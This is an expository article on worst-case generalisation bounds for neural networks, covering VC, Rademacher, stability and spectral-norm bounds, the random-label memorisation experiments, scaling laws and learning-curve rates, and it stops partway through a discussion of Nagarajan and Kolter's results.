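# Worst-case generalisation bounds for neural networks: why they exceed observed error, and what they say about scaling

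## What a generalisation bound promises

A generalisation bound is a theorem in statistical learning theory that limits how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. In their review *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) define generalisation as a model's ability to predict accurately on new data from the same distribution as the training data. For neural networks, the bounds are often far above the measured error, and some exceed the largest possible error. Lavie, Levi and Kahn also note that networks often generalise well even when the conditions of the available proofs don't hold.

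A bound that is much too high may still be useful, because it may correctly predict how fast error falls as the training set grows, or which changes to a model help. Those predictions have to be checked against measured errors, training runs, or simpler problems that mathematicians can solve exactly.

### Two averages

For a network that sorts photographs into categories, a loss function gives each prediction a number, in the simplest case 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one. The population risk is the network's expected loss on a new photograph from the same source. Nobody can compute it exactly without the whole source, but the error on a held-out test set estimates it. The empirical risk is the average loss on the n training examples. The generalisation gap is the population risk minus the empirical risk, so a network that errs on 2% of its training photographs and would err on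 7% of new ones has a gap of 0.05.

Training is a search through a class of models, H. For a neural network, H contains every function it can compute with some setting of its weights. A model with the lowest empirical risk in H is called an empirical risk minimiser, or ERM.

Suppose first that someone fixes a single model before drawing any data. Its empirical risk is then an average of n independent numbers, each with the population risk as its expected value, and the average will probably land close to that value. Hoeffding's inequality makes this exact. If every loss lies between 0 and 1, then for any ε > 0

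P(population risk − empirical risk > ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²).

With 50,000 examples and ε = 0.01, the right-hand side is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. A held-out test set is trustworthy because the model was fixed before the test examples were drawn, so this bound applies.

Training breaks this premise because the algorithm chooses its model after the data arrive, and chooses it for its low empirical risk. If each model has a 1 in 22,000 chance of looking a percentage point better than it is, a class of several hundred thousand models may well contain a few that do, and a search for low empirical risk tends to find them. A guarantee for the chosen model therefore has to cover every model the search could have returned. Theorists call this property uniform convergence, meaning that empirical risk and population risk are close for all models in the class at once.

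### The price of searching

For a finite class, uniform convergence takes one more step. The union bound is the elementary fact that the probability of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their probabilities. Applied to the |H| events "this model's gap exceeds ε", it gives

P(some model in H has a gap above ε) ≤ |H| · exp(−2nε²).

Set the right-hand side equal to a small failure probability δ and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, every model in H satisfies

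generalisation gap ≤ √( (log|H| + log 1/δ) / 2n ),

where the logarithms are natural. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in their textbook *Understanding Machine Learning*, prove the two-sided version, which has 2|H| in place of |H|, and draw the consequence for the ERM. If training and population risk differ by at most ε for every model, the ERM's population risk exceeds that of the best model in the class by at most 2ε: one ε for the ERM's own gap, and one for the best model's.

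A network's weights are real numbers, so on paper its class is infinite. On a computer it isn't, since each weight occupies a fixed number of bits. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call this the discretization trick. A network with one million 32-bit weights has at most 2^32,000,000 possible settings, so log|H| is about 22.2 million. With 50,000 training examples and δ = 0.01, the bound comes to

√( 22,200,000 / 100,000 ) ≈ 15.

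The gap cannot exceed 1. A bound is called vacuous if it is no better than the largest possible error or the error of random guessing.

The formula also limits how large H can be for a given gap. To guarantee a gap of 0.1 from the same 50,000 examples, log|H| can be at most about 2 × 50,000 × 0.1² = 1,000, which is some 1,440 bits, or 180 bytes. About two lines of text would therefore have to be enough to identify the trained network from a list drawn up before training. The network's million weights fill four million bytes, and guaranteeing the same gap while allowing every setting of them would require 1.1 billion photographs.

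The derivation is correct and 15 is a true upper limit, but the bound is loose for three reasons. First, the union bound adds up failure probabilities as though no two models ever failed on the same training set, but two networks that differ only in the last bit of one weight nearly always fail together. Storing the weights in 64 bits instead of 32 therefore raises the bound from 15 to 21 without making any difference a user would notice, and Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David concede that this dependence on number format is a defect. Second, the bound covers every model in the class, including those that no training run would ever reach, because the proof does not use the training algorithm. Third, it holds for every data distribution, including both natural photographs and meaningless labels. A guarantee that holds for even the least favourable member of a stated class is called a worst-case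 bound.

Under stronger assumptions, the formula changes. Zhao (2026) shows in the monograph *From Approximation to Emergence* that if some model in the class is perfect and training finds a model with no training errors, that model's population risk is at most (log|H| + log 1/δ)/n. This bound shrinks as 1/n instead of 1/√n. It improves the guarantee for a 180-byte model from 0.1 to 0.02 but worsens it for the million-weight network from 15 to 444, because the faster rate only helps when n is large relative to log|H|. Another refinement divides the failure probability δ unequally among the models, giving a larger share to those with shorter descriptions.

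### Richness without counting bits

Two other complexity measures, which quantify the richness of a class, do not depend on how a computer stores the weights. One is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, which is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "positive above this threshold" on a line have VC dimension 1, because they can give one point either label but cannot make the left of two points positive and the right one negative. The number of parameters does not reliably indicate the VC dimension. For example, classifiers that follow the sign of sin(ax) have one parameter, a, but an infinite VC dimension.

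Rademacher complexity measures how well the best model in the class can match random plus and minus signs attached to the points in a typical sample. It depends on the data source, so it can be small for a class whose VC dimension is large.

Measuring capacity differently does not by itmake the bound informative for a network with a million weights. For networks whose units output only a sign, Zhao derives a VC dimension of at most order p log p for p weights. The resulting bound falls below 1 only when there are at least about as many examples as weights.

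No proof that covers every distribution could improve on the VC bound by much. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show that the number of examples needed for uniform convergence is bounded above and below by constant multiples of the VC dimension. The lower bound uses a set of 2n points that the class can label in every possible way, any of which may be the true labelling. A learner that has seen n examples has not seen at least half of the points, and those examples give no information about the labels of the rest. For some labelling, its error is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, even though the class contains a perfect model. The VC bound is therefore fairly accurate for this hard problem, but classifying photographs may be a very different one.

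The minimax rate is the fastest decline in error that any method can guarantee for the hardest target in a stated class. For two-way classification where some model in the class makes no errors, *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) gives this rate as the VC dimension divided by the number of training examples, up to constants and capped at 1.

### Three sources of error

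The generalisation gap compares a model with its own training record. To see where error comes from, theorists compare the model with the best predictor of any kind, which may itself err if the labels are noisy. The difference is the excess error. Bottou and Bousquet (2007), in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, split it into three parts:

excess error = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error.

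Approximation error is the gap in risk between the best model in the class and the best possible predictor. Estimation error is the extra risk from minimising risk on a finite sample instead of over the population. Optimisation error is the further difference in risk when training stops at a model other than the empirical risk minimiser. A larger class lowers approximation error but typically raises estimation error. More data lowers estimation error. Stopping training earlier raises optimisation error but saves computing time, which can be used to process more examples.

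Bottou and Bousquet study the tradeoff between reducing optimisation error and processing more data. When data are scarce but computing time is plentiful, one may as well reduce the optimisation error to zero. When computing time is the limit, a less precise optimiser that processes more data can reach a lower population risk. They conclude that stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each example, is among the worst of the four algorithms they compare at minimising training loss but among the best at reaching a given population risk.

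Bottou and Bousquet's argument compares upper bounds rather than errors, as they acknowledge. They write that people often accept that such bounds "give a realistic idea of the actual convergence rates", and that anyone who doubts this can read the results as statements about guaranteed rates. Read that way, the results are safe but don't predict what an algorithm will do on a particular problem. Treating them as actual rates requires an empirical assumption, and the rate then depends on which bound is used. For models with d parameters that enter linearly, trained on n examples, the simple uniform-convergence bound on estimation error is proportional to √(d/n), which they call pessimistic in many important cases. Under more favourable conditions they cite bounds of order (d/n · log(n/d))^α, with α anywhere from 1/2 to 1. The guaranteed rate for the same class of models therefore depends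 on what one assumes about the loss and the data.

These bounds also hold the hypothesis class fixed and leave approximation error out of the rate analysis. This is a serious omission for modern networks because their builders enlarge the model and the data together.

### Scaling laws

Practitioners meanwhile measured the rates directly. A scaling law is a power law fitted to the losses of many training runs, with data, parameters or computing power on the horizontal axis. The best-known example for language models comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and fitted the final loss with

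L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Fitting supplies the five constants E, A, B, α and β.

The form follows the classical split of risk. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which remains above zero because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the approximation error, the extra loss that a perfectly trained network has because its size is limited. B/D^β combines estimation error, from the finite sample, with optimisation error, from the finite number of training steps. It is not the generalisation gap. These models were trained on each token about once, so Hoffmann and colleagues could use the smoothed training loss as an unbiased estimate of test loss. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) divides the loss differently, using "approximation gap" to mean all of the training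 loss above E, whether the cause is a small model or imperfect training.

Because training computation is roughly proportional to N × D, the fitted formula implies that the best model size grows as computation to the power β/(α + β). The constants A and B shift the optimum by a fixed factor but do not change this growth rate. An earlier scaling law had implied that ten times the computation should be used to train a model 5.5 times larger on 1.8 times the data. The new fits implied roughly equal growth in both, about 3.2 times each. Hoffmann and colleagues then trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, which had used the same amount of computation.

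A fitted scaling law describes the range of runs used to fit it. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula describes the original runs well when fitted to all of them. When the larger runs are held out, its predictions for them become less accurate as the gap in computing power between the fitted and held-out runs grows.

### Level, slope and direction

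Much of a scaling law has the form error = c·n^(−a), which is a straight line on log-log axes. The exponent a sets the line's steepness, and the prefactor c sets its height. A bound can be read in the same way, and either its exponent or its prefactor may be accurate when the other is not.

The level is the size of the error. At 15, the finite-class bound fails on level without need of an experiment.

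Direction means which changes raise the error and which lower it. The finite-class bound falls as data are added, as measured error generally does. But the bound doubles when the number of weights quadruples, while in the fitted law of Hoffmann and colleagues more parameters mean a lower loss. The two results don't contradict each other, because the bound limits only the generalisation gap and the loss also includes approximation error. Still, choosing a model's size to minimise the bound would favour small networks.

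The slope is the rate of change with scale, and it depends on whether scale means data, parameters or computing power. The finite-class bound falls as n^(−1/2), so four times the data halve it. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refits the Chinchilla data with the same formula, and Finzi and colleagues take the data exponent β = 0.37 from it. At that exponent, halving the data term requires about 6.5 times the data. The two slopes describe different quantities, so neither refutes the other, but the difference shows why a bound's exponent cannot simply be used as a forecast.

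An upper bound on error can shrink at a different rate from the error itself as the number of examples grows. Suppose a source produces one rare kind of input with probability p, and a learner is always right except that it errs on the rare kind until it has seen one example of it. The chance that n examples include none of the rare kind is (1 − p)^n, so the learner's expected error is p(1 − p)^n. For any fixed p between 0 and 1, this error falls exponentially with n. But a bound that holds for every p must be at least as large as the highest error any p gives at each n, which is about 0.37/n, so the bound can fall no faster than a power law with exponent 1.

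| Training examples | Worst case over all p | p = 1 in 100 | p = 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.035 | 0.0090 | 0.00099 |
| 100 | 0.0037 | 0.0037 | 0.00090 |
| 1,000 | 0.00037 | 0.0000004 | 0.00037 |

Between 10 and 100 examples, the worst-case error falls about tenfold, while the error for p = 1 in 1,000 falls by less than 10%. Between 100 and 1,000 examples, the worst-case error again falls about tenfold, while the error for p = 1 in 100 falls more than eight-thousandfold. For each number of examples, some source has exactly the worst-case error, but no single source has it for every number of examples.

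Bousquet and colleagues make this criticism of classical theory in general. A worst-case rate traces the upper envelope of all the learning curves, and the distribution that reaches the envelope may differ at each sample size. To observe the rate, one would have to train on many data sources and keep only the worst result at each sample size. In practice, people fix one source and add data, and Bousquet and colleagues cite experiments from the early 1990s in which error fell much faster than the worst-case rate. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review, points out that the real curve can even wiggle as long as it stays below the bound.

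Theorists can ask for a guarantee about each distribution separately. *On the Learning Curves of Revenue Maximization* (2026) distinguishes a uniform bound, which has one set of constants for all distributions, from a "universal" rate, whose constants can depend on the distribution. When a perfect model is available, the error of any finite class falls exponentially for each fixed distribution, even though the uniform rate is only 1/n. Hanneke and Xu (2024), in *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization*, proved that under the same condition ERM has only four kinds of learning curve: exponential, 1/n, log(n)/n and arbitrarily slow. This does not settle the slope for a real network either. The million-weight network belongs to a finite class, but the standard proof of exponential decline gives no useful bound for it until n passes at least 22 million, and far more on most distributions.

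A bound does eventually limit how slowly the gap can shrink, because a gap that kept falling more slowly than its bound would end up exceeding it. How many examples that takes depends on how far the gap starts below the bound. Suppose the million-weight network had a true gap of 0.1 at 50,000 examples, and the gap shrank only as n^(−0.1), far more slowly than the bound's n^(−1/2). The gap would reach the bound at about 14 billion examples. Up to that point, the bound is compatible with this slow decline, with a fast one and, for part of the range, with no decline at all.

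Determining the slope requires a lower bound that falls at the same rate and holds for a single distribution as n grows. The usual minimax lower bound is not enough, because it may use a different worst-case distribution at each n. A lower bound for a fixed distribution is much harder to prove, though a proof exists for linear regression.

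## Image classifiers that can memorise random labels

The finite-class bound for a million-weight network came to 15 because the proof counts every setting of the weights, including settings that no training run would reach. In the mid-2010s theorists hoped that gradient descent reaches only a small, simple part of the class, and that a bound counting only the models in that part would be informative. Researchers call the size of that part the effective capacity. *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes the mood in early 2016 as cautiously optimistic.

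Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain how an experiment can test the hope that effective capacity is small. If every label is random, no model can predict the label of a new photograph, so the population risk stays at the level of guessing. If the effective capacity is also small, training error and population risk are close for every model that training can reach, so the training error must stay near the level of guessing too. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) ran the experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, and the training error fell to zero.

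### The experiment

Most of the runs used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs, each 32 pixels square and belonging to one of ten classes, such as dogs or ships. Zhang and colleagues trained small versions of Inception and AlexNet, two convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image. They also trained two multilayer perceptrons, which connect every unit in one layer to every unit in the next. They then replaced all the training labels with random ones, kept those labels fixed throughout, and trained again with the same stochastic gradient descent settings.

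| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels, regularisers on | Test accuracy, true labels, regularisers off | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 89.05% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Inception without batch normalisation | 1,649,402 | 83.00% | 82.00% | 100% | 10.12% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 81.22% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
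| Perceptron, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 53.35% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Perceptron, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.39% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Every network also reached at least 99.8% training accuracy on the true labels. Training accuracy is therefore almost useless for predicting which networks will do well on new photographs, or even for telling whether the labels contained any pattern to learn. The number of weights is not much better. The perceptron with one hidden layer has the fewest weights and the largest generalisation gap on true labels, though five networks with such different designs are weak evidence about the effect of size.

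Zhang and colleagues found that random labels slowed training only by a small constant factor, which *The paper that killed deep learning theory* puts at 1.5 to 3.5. They also altered the images instead of the labels, by applying the same pixel shuffle to every image, applying a different shuffle to each, or replacing the pixels with Gaussian noise. Inception fitted the training set every time. It began to fit the individually shuffled images and the noise sooner than the random labels, possibly because such images lie further apart than photographs of the same kind of object. When only some of the labels were random, Inception still fitted the whole training set, and its test error rose steadily towards 90% as the share of random labels grew. It was evidently learning from the correct labels while memorising the wrong ones.

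ImageNet is a harder test, with 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes. With random labels, the larger Inception V3 network ranked the assigned label first for 95.20% of the training images. Its test accuracy was 0.11%, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing. Zhang and colleagues had not tuned the training settings for random labels, and they think tuning might have raised the training accuracy to 100%.

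Zhang and colleagues tested whether regularisers, which are meant to confine training to simpler models, explain why networks generalise. They switched three on and off: data augmentation (random crops and similar changes to the training images), weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and dropout (silencing random units during training). Without any of them, test accuracy on ImageNet fell from 77.84% to 59.80%, and augmentation alone raised it to 72.95%. With dropout and weight decay on, Inception V3 still fitted 91.18% of the random labels. One exception was AlexNet with weight decay, which failed to converge on random CIFAR-10 labels. They conclude that regularisation is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for controlling generalisation error. The 18-point loss matters a great deal in practice, but the unregularised network still classifies most new images correctly among 1,000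 classes, which regularisation can't explain.

### Bounds that ignore the labels

The unregularised Inception network has a generalisation gap of about 0.14 with true labels and 0.90 with random ones. A valid bound that takes the same value in both cases must therefore be at least about 0.90, which is the error rate of random guessing among ten classes. Changing the labels does not change the architecture, the images, the training algorithm or the number of examples, so every bound that uses only these is vacuous here.

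Take the finite-class bound first, and count only the networks that training can return. There are 10^50,000 ways to label the CIFAR-10 training set. If training can fit nearly all of them, it must be able to return nearly that many different networks, and log|H| is about 115,000. With δ = 0.01 the bound comes to

√( 115,000 / 100,000 ) ≈ 1.07.

This is far below 15, but still above the largest possible gap.

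For Rademacher complexity the connection is closer, because its definition is almost a description of the experiment. For networks that output +1 or −1, the empirical Rademacher complexity on inputs x₁, …, xₙ is

R = average over random signs σ of [ max over h in H of (1/n) Σ σᵢh(xᵢ) ].

If some network in H matches all the signs, every product σᵢh(xᵢ) equals 1 and so does the maximum. If this happens for nearly every choice of signs, R is about 1, its largest possible value. Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026), in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, quote the standard bound in a slightly sharpened form, which for two classes becomes

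generalisation gap ≤ R + 3√( log(1/δ) / 2n ).

With R = 1, 50,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the right-hand side is 1.02. R does not depend on the true labels, so the result is the same for them. One random labelling is nearly enough to estimate R, because changing one sign moves the maximum by at most 2/n. The chance that the maximum for one labelling exceeds the average by more than 0.02 is at most about 1 in 22,000. The experiment used ten classes instead of two, but Zhang and colleagues write that the same observations hold for related two-class problems.

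The VC dimension concerns fitting every labelling of some set of points, and the experiment tried only a few, so bounding it takes one more step. Zhao gives a lemma showing that a class of VC dimension k can label n points in at most C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,k) ways, where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. Dividing this by the 2^n possible labellings gives the probability that n tosses of a fair coin give at most k heads. For n = 50,000 and k = 24,500, that is about 4 in a million. A class that fits a random two-way labelling of 50,000 points therefore almost certainly has a VC dimension above 24,500, and the minimax rate, VC dimension over n, is then about one half or more before constants.

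Uniform stability is the largest change, over all training sets and test points, in the loss on a test point when one training example is replaced by another, so it does not measure the class. Zhao proves that the expected gap cannot exceed the stability constant. The gap on random labels is 0.90, so the constant is at least 0.90. Because it covers all training sets, it is no smaller for the true labels. Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, two of the paper's five authors, had derived a stability bound for stochastic gradient descent a year earlier.

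Zhang and colleagues add a proof that memorising takes only a modest network. Take n distinct images with d pixel values each.

1. Choose d weights that combine the pixel values of each image into a single number, different for each image. Order the images so that x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ.
2. Add n units, where unit j outputs max(x − bⱼ, 0), and interleave the thresholds with the images: b₁ < x₁ < b₂ < x₂ < … < bₙ < xₙ. Image 1 activates only unit 1, image 2 activates units 1 and 2, and so on.
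3. Let the network output the weighted sum of the units. Choose w₁ so that image 1 gets its label, then w₂ so that image 2 does. Unit 2 is silent on image 1, so the second choice leaves the first label alone. Continue to image n.

This takes d + n + n = 2n + d weights. For CIFAR-10, with images cropped to 28 × 28 pixels in three colours, the total is 102,352, less than a tenth of the number in any network in the table. The construction works for every set of n distinct images and every labelling, so for this class R is exactly 1 and the VC dimension is at least n. It proves only that suitable weights exist, and the experiment was needed to show that gradient descent finds such weights in ordinary networks.

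### The VC dimension of ReLU networks

The units in that construction are rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. They are the usual choice in practice. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, determined the VC dimension of ReLU networks almost exactly. If d(W, L) is the largest VC dimension of any such network with W weights and L layers, then

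c · W L log(W/L) ≤ d(W, L) ≤ C · W L log W

for some constants c and C. Unless the network is absurdly deep, the two sides differ only by a constant factor.

The VC dimension of a network with W weights is about W log W for sign units. ReLUs add a factor of depth, because a ReLU network can store many labels in one weight. Bartlett and colleagues write the labels of m points as the m binary digits of a single weight and use n such weights. The input selects a weight and a digit, and the later layers extract and output that digit. All mn digits can be chosen freely, so the network can label mn points in every possible way. Deeper networks can extract more digits from each weight.

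The formula doesn't specify c and C, but the theorems behind it contain explicit numbers. For one million weights and at most ten layers, the construction can store 12 digits in each of 905,716 weights and use the rest to extract them, which gives a VC dimension of at least 10.9 million. The upper bound is about 314 million for any network of this size, and 128 million for a plain network with nine hidden layers of 333 units.

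If the data source draws uniformly from the 10.9 million points and coin tosses have fixed their labels, a learner given 50,000 examples has seen fewer than 0.5% of the points, and its expected error is at least 49.7%. A vacuous bound is therefore correct for this source. The source is peculiar, though, because its network has more than 900,000 inputs and each point encodes the position of a digit.

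### A new worst case at every sample size

The VC bound is a uniform guarantee, which differs from a universal one in the order of the quantifiers. Write R(n) for a rate such as 1/n. A uniform guarantee has the form

there are constants C, c such that, for every distribution and every n, expected error ≤ C·R(cn),

and a universal guarantee has the form

for every distribution there are constants C, c such that, for every n, expected error ≤ C·R(cn).

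Under the first, an opponent may choose the distribution after learning n. If the class has VC dimension d and contains a perfect model, a good choice for the opponent is to extend the earlier example from one rare input to d − 1, giving each probability 1/n and putting the rest on a single common point. The learner has to guess the labels of the rare points missing from its sample, so its expected error is about 0.18(d − 1)/n.

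In *Can neural networks do better than the Vapnik-Chervonenkis bounds?* (1990), Cohn and Tesauro measured how error changes with the number of training examples when the distribution stays fixed. They trained networks with 50 inputs and no hidden units on two tasks. In the majority task, the inputs are 0 or 1, and the correct output is 1 if more than half of them are 1. In the threshold task, the inputs are real numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct output is 1 if their sum exceeds 25. They trained 20 networks at each training set size, from 40 to 500 examples, discarded the few runs that did not converge, and tested the others on 2,048 new examples. When plotted against the number of training examples, n, the logarithm of the error is a straight line if error falls exponentially, while the reciprocal is a straight line if error falls as 1/n.

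The majority data fitted an exponential, with a squared correlation of 0.982. The threshold data fitted 1/n better than an exponential (0.996 against 0.943). A harder pair of tasks, with 26 inputs, three hidden units and up to 1,000 examples, divided the same way, although Cohn and Tesauro were cautious about the binary task because part of its curve seemed slower than exponential. All four curves lay below the VC bounds. The curves for real-valued inputs were within a small constant factor of one of the bounds, so the worst-case theory was about right on both their level and their slope. It was wrong about the slope for binary inputs, even though the VC dimension is the same.

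Theories from statistical physics had attributed exponential curves to a gap in the range of possible errors, meaning that no networks are almost but not quite perfect. Cohn and Tesauro looked for this gap in *How Tight Are the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Bounds?* (1992) and found no evidence of it.

Bousquet and colleagues later proved that when some model in a nontrivial class is perfect, the best universal rate can only be exponential, 1/n, or arbitrarily slow. Threshold rules show the difference between the first two. If the threshold and inputs are whole numbers, a learner is finished once it has seen the nearest possible input on each side of the threshold, and the chance of still missing one of them falls exponentially. On the real line there may be no nearest input, so some interval always remains between the highest negative and the lowest positive example, and its probability shrinks as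 1/n. For the class of all functions, the best rate is arbitrarily slow. Error goes to zero for every distribution, but no rate can be guaranteed in advance.

In general, a guessing game determines which rate applies. An opponent names a point, the learner predicts its label, and the opponent declares the prediction wrong, provided that some model in the class agrees with all the answers so far. If an infinite tree of questions lets the opponent keep doing this whatever the learner predicts, the exponential rate is impossible. If the opponent can do so while naming one point in the first round, two in the second and so on, with every pattern of labels still available for each group, the rate is arbitrarily slow. *Multiclass Learnability Beyond the PAC Framework* (2022) extends the three rates to problems with any bounded number of labels, which covers datasets like CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

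The VC dimension of a class does not determine whether error on a fixed distribution falls faster than the worst-case rate. Bousquet and colleagues describe a class with infinite VC dimension that can be learned at an exponential rate. They also cite a 1998 result that for each d there is a class of VC dimension d where every learner, on some fixed distribution, has an error of at least a constant times d/n for infinitely many sample sizes n. For those classes, the worst-case rate also applies to a single distribution.

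The theory agrees only partly with the measurements of the 1990s. A network without hidden units computes finitely many functions of 50 binary inputs, which implies an exponential rate, while real inputs imply a rate of 1/n. But there are at least 2^1,225 such functions of binary inputs, so even if every wrong function were wrong half the time, the standard proof would give no useful bound before 1,225 examples. Cohn and Tesauro saw the exponential curve well before 500. The theory is even less useful for predicting the error of image classifiers. A ReLU network of fixed size has a finite VC dimension and can compute thresholds, so its best universal rate is 1/n whenever some setting of its weights makes no errors. However, the constants depend on the distribution of photographs, and nobody knows them.

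### Bounds that use the data

Zhang and colleagues reissued their paper in 2021 as *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*. In 2026, Sterkenburg and colleagues pointed out that the classical theorems still stand, because the experiment shows only that these networks do not meet the theorems' premise of a simple class. A class without a useful guarantee may still generalise well on distributions that suit it. *The paper that killed deep learning theory* therefore goes too far in suggesting that no network with even 100,000 parameters "should be able to do anything useful" on new data if the VC results were tight.

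Sterkenburg and colleagues also give an argument that needs no measure of complexity. If a fraction q of labels is unpredictable even for the best possible classifier, a network with zero training error has a generalisation gap of at least q, however many examples it fits. They call all bounds vacuous in that situation, which seems too strong when q is small, since a bound of 0.06 on a gap of 0.05 would be informative. But the argument rules out any bound that shrinks to zero while the network continues to fit noisy labels perfectly.

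The experiment leaves room for bounds whose value changes with the labels. Leroux and colleagues survey one family, which covers only the set of weights that a training run visits on the data at hand. Most of these bounds follow one pattern:

gap ≲ √( (complexity of the visited set + its dependence on the data + log 1/δ) / n ).

The second term accounts for choosing the set after seeing the data. Without it, one could choose a set containing only the final network, which has zero complexity, and claim the guarantee that applies to a model fixed in advance. Leroux and colleagues report that nobody has a usable estimate of this term for the optimisers in common use. Newer bounds replace it with a stability constant that must hold for every training set, including those with random labels. These bounds can therefore separate true labels from random ones only if the visited sets differ in complexity.

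Other bounds use the trained weights, through their norms or through the margin by which the network scores the right label above the others. Zhang and colleagues had already tried the idea on a linear method that fits the MNIST handwritten digits perfectly. Among all perfect fits, gradient descent started from zero finds the one with the smallest norm, and its test error was 1.2%. Preprocessing the images with a wavelet transform halved the error to 0.6% but raised the norm from about 220 to 390.

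## Norm-based bounds that grow as data is added

The wavelet example shows that the norm of the weights alone is a poor guide to generalisation. Other bounds combine the norms of a network's layers with its margins.

### The spectral-norm margin bound

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved one of the most influential bounds of this kind. An example's margin, the correct label's score minus the highest other score, is negative when the network errs. For ReLU networks with L layers, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every setting of the weights and every γ > 0:

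population risk ≤ (share of training examples with margin γ or less) + Õ( ‖X‖R / (γn) + √(log(1/δ)/n) ).

The symbol Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors. R is the spectral complexity,

R = (s₁ · s₂ · … · s_L) · [ (b₁/s₁)^(2/3) + … + (b_L/s_L)^(2/3) ]^(3/2).

‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared lengths of the training inputs. If every input has length B, then ‖X‖ = B√n and the main term is BR/(γ√n). This term falls as n^(−1/2) if R/γ stays the same as n grows. Raising γ lowers the main term but makes more training examples count as failures.

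The spectral norm sᵢ is the largest factor by which the weight matrix of layer i can stretch a vector. The product of these norms over all layers limits how much the network's scores can change per unit of change in the input. The other quantity, bᵢ, is the distance between the layer's weights and a reference matrix fixed before training, such as zero or the initial weights. Each unit's incoming weights differ from their reference values by a vector, and bᵢ is the sum of the lengths of these vectors over all units in the layer.

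The margin and the spectral norms have to appear together in a bound. Doubling every weight in a five-layer ReLU network without bias terms multiplies all scores, and so all margins, by 32, but changes no prediction. A bound that divided by γ without including the norms would therefore fall by a factor of 32, and *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that it would not be valid. In the spectral bound, with zero as the reference, R also rises by a factor of 32, which cancels the increase in γ.

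The product over layers comes from the way the proof counts networks. The proof replaces each layer's weights with a nearby entry from a finite list, which slightly changes the layer's output. Every later layer can stretch that change by up to its spectral norm, so the proof multiplies all the norms together. In a particular network, however, a layer may shrink the direction that the previous layer stretches most. For example, one layer might double its first input and halve its second, and the next might halve the first and double the second. Each layer has a spectral norm of 2. Five such pairs return any positive input unchanged, but the product of their spectral norms is 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

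A better proof could not entirely remove the product of the layers' spectral norms from the bound. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky show that for the class of all ReLU networks whose product is at most r, the Rademacher complexity is at least proportional to r. Some networks in the class stretch their inputs by that much, and a guarantee for the class has to cover them.

Outside the logarithms, the bound does not depend explicitly on the number of layers or units, but both affect it through the norms. In a layer of 1,024 units with random weights at a commonly used scale, each unit's incoming weights have length about 1 and the spectral norm is about 2. With zero as the reference, b/s is therefore about 512. Five such layers give R ≈ 2⁵ × 5^(3/2) × 512 ≈ 183,000. With 50,000 examples and B equal to γ, the main term is about 820 before constants and logarithms. Using the initial weights as the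 reference helps, because b then measures only how far the weights move during training.

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky tested the bound on AlexNet, trained without regularisation on CIFAR-10 with true and with random labels. The product of spectral norms closely followed the generalisation gap until the gap levelled off, then kept growing. Dividing the product by the margin removed this later growth. Raw margins looked much the same for true and random labels, but margins divided by R‖X‖/n were clearly smaller for random labels. These normalised margins were far larger for MNIST, an easier dataset, than for CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, they looked like those of CIFAR-10 with random labels. The bound therefore changes in the right direction when the labels become harder to learn, but none of these comparisons varied n.

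### More data, larger bound

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, varied the training set size, n. They argue that a bound should fall at the same rate as the error as n grows, a requirement they describe as natural but largely overlooked.

Nagarajan and Kolter trained fully connected networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 on MNIST samples of different sizes, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 1. They stopped training when the network classified 99% of the training examples correctly with a margin of at least 10. The loss was cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the margins grow, so comparing networks trained on different amounts of data requires a stopping rule of this kind. With γ = 10, the first term of the bound is at most 0.01, and they plotted the rest of the bound.

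Test error fell as n^(−0.43), where n is the number of training examples, while the spectral bound and a similar one by Neyshabur and colleagues grew at least as fast as n^0.68. Between 128 and 32,768 examples, these exponents imply an elevenfold fall in test error and a 43-fold rise in the bounds. The bounds ranged from roughly ten thousand to a few hundred thousand.

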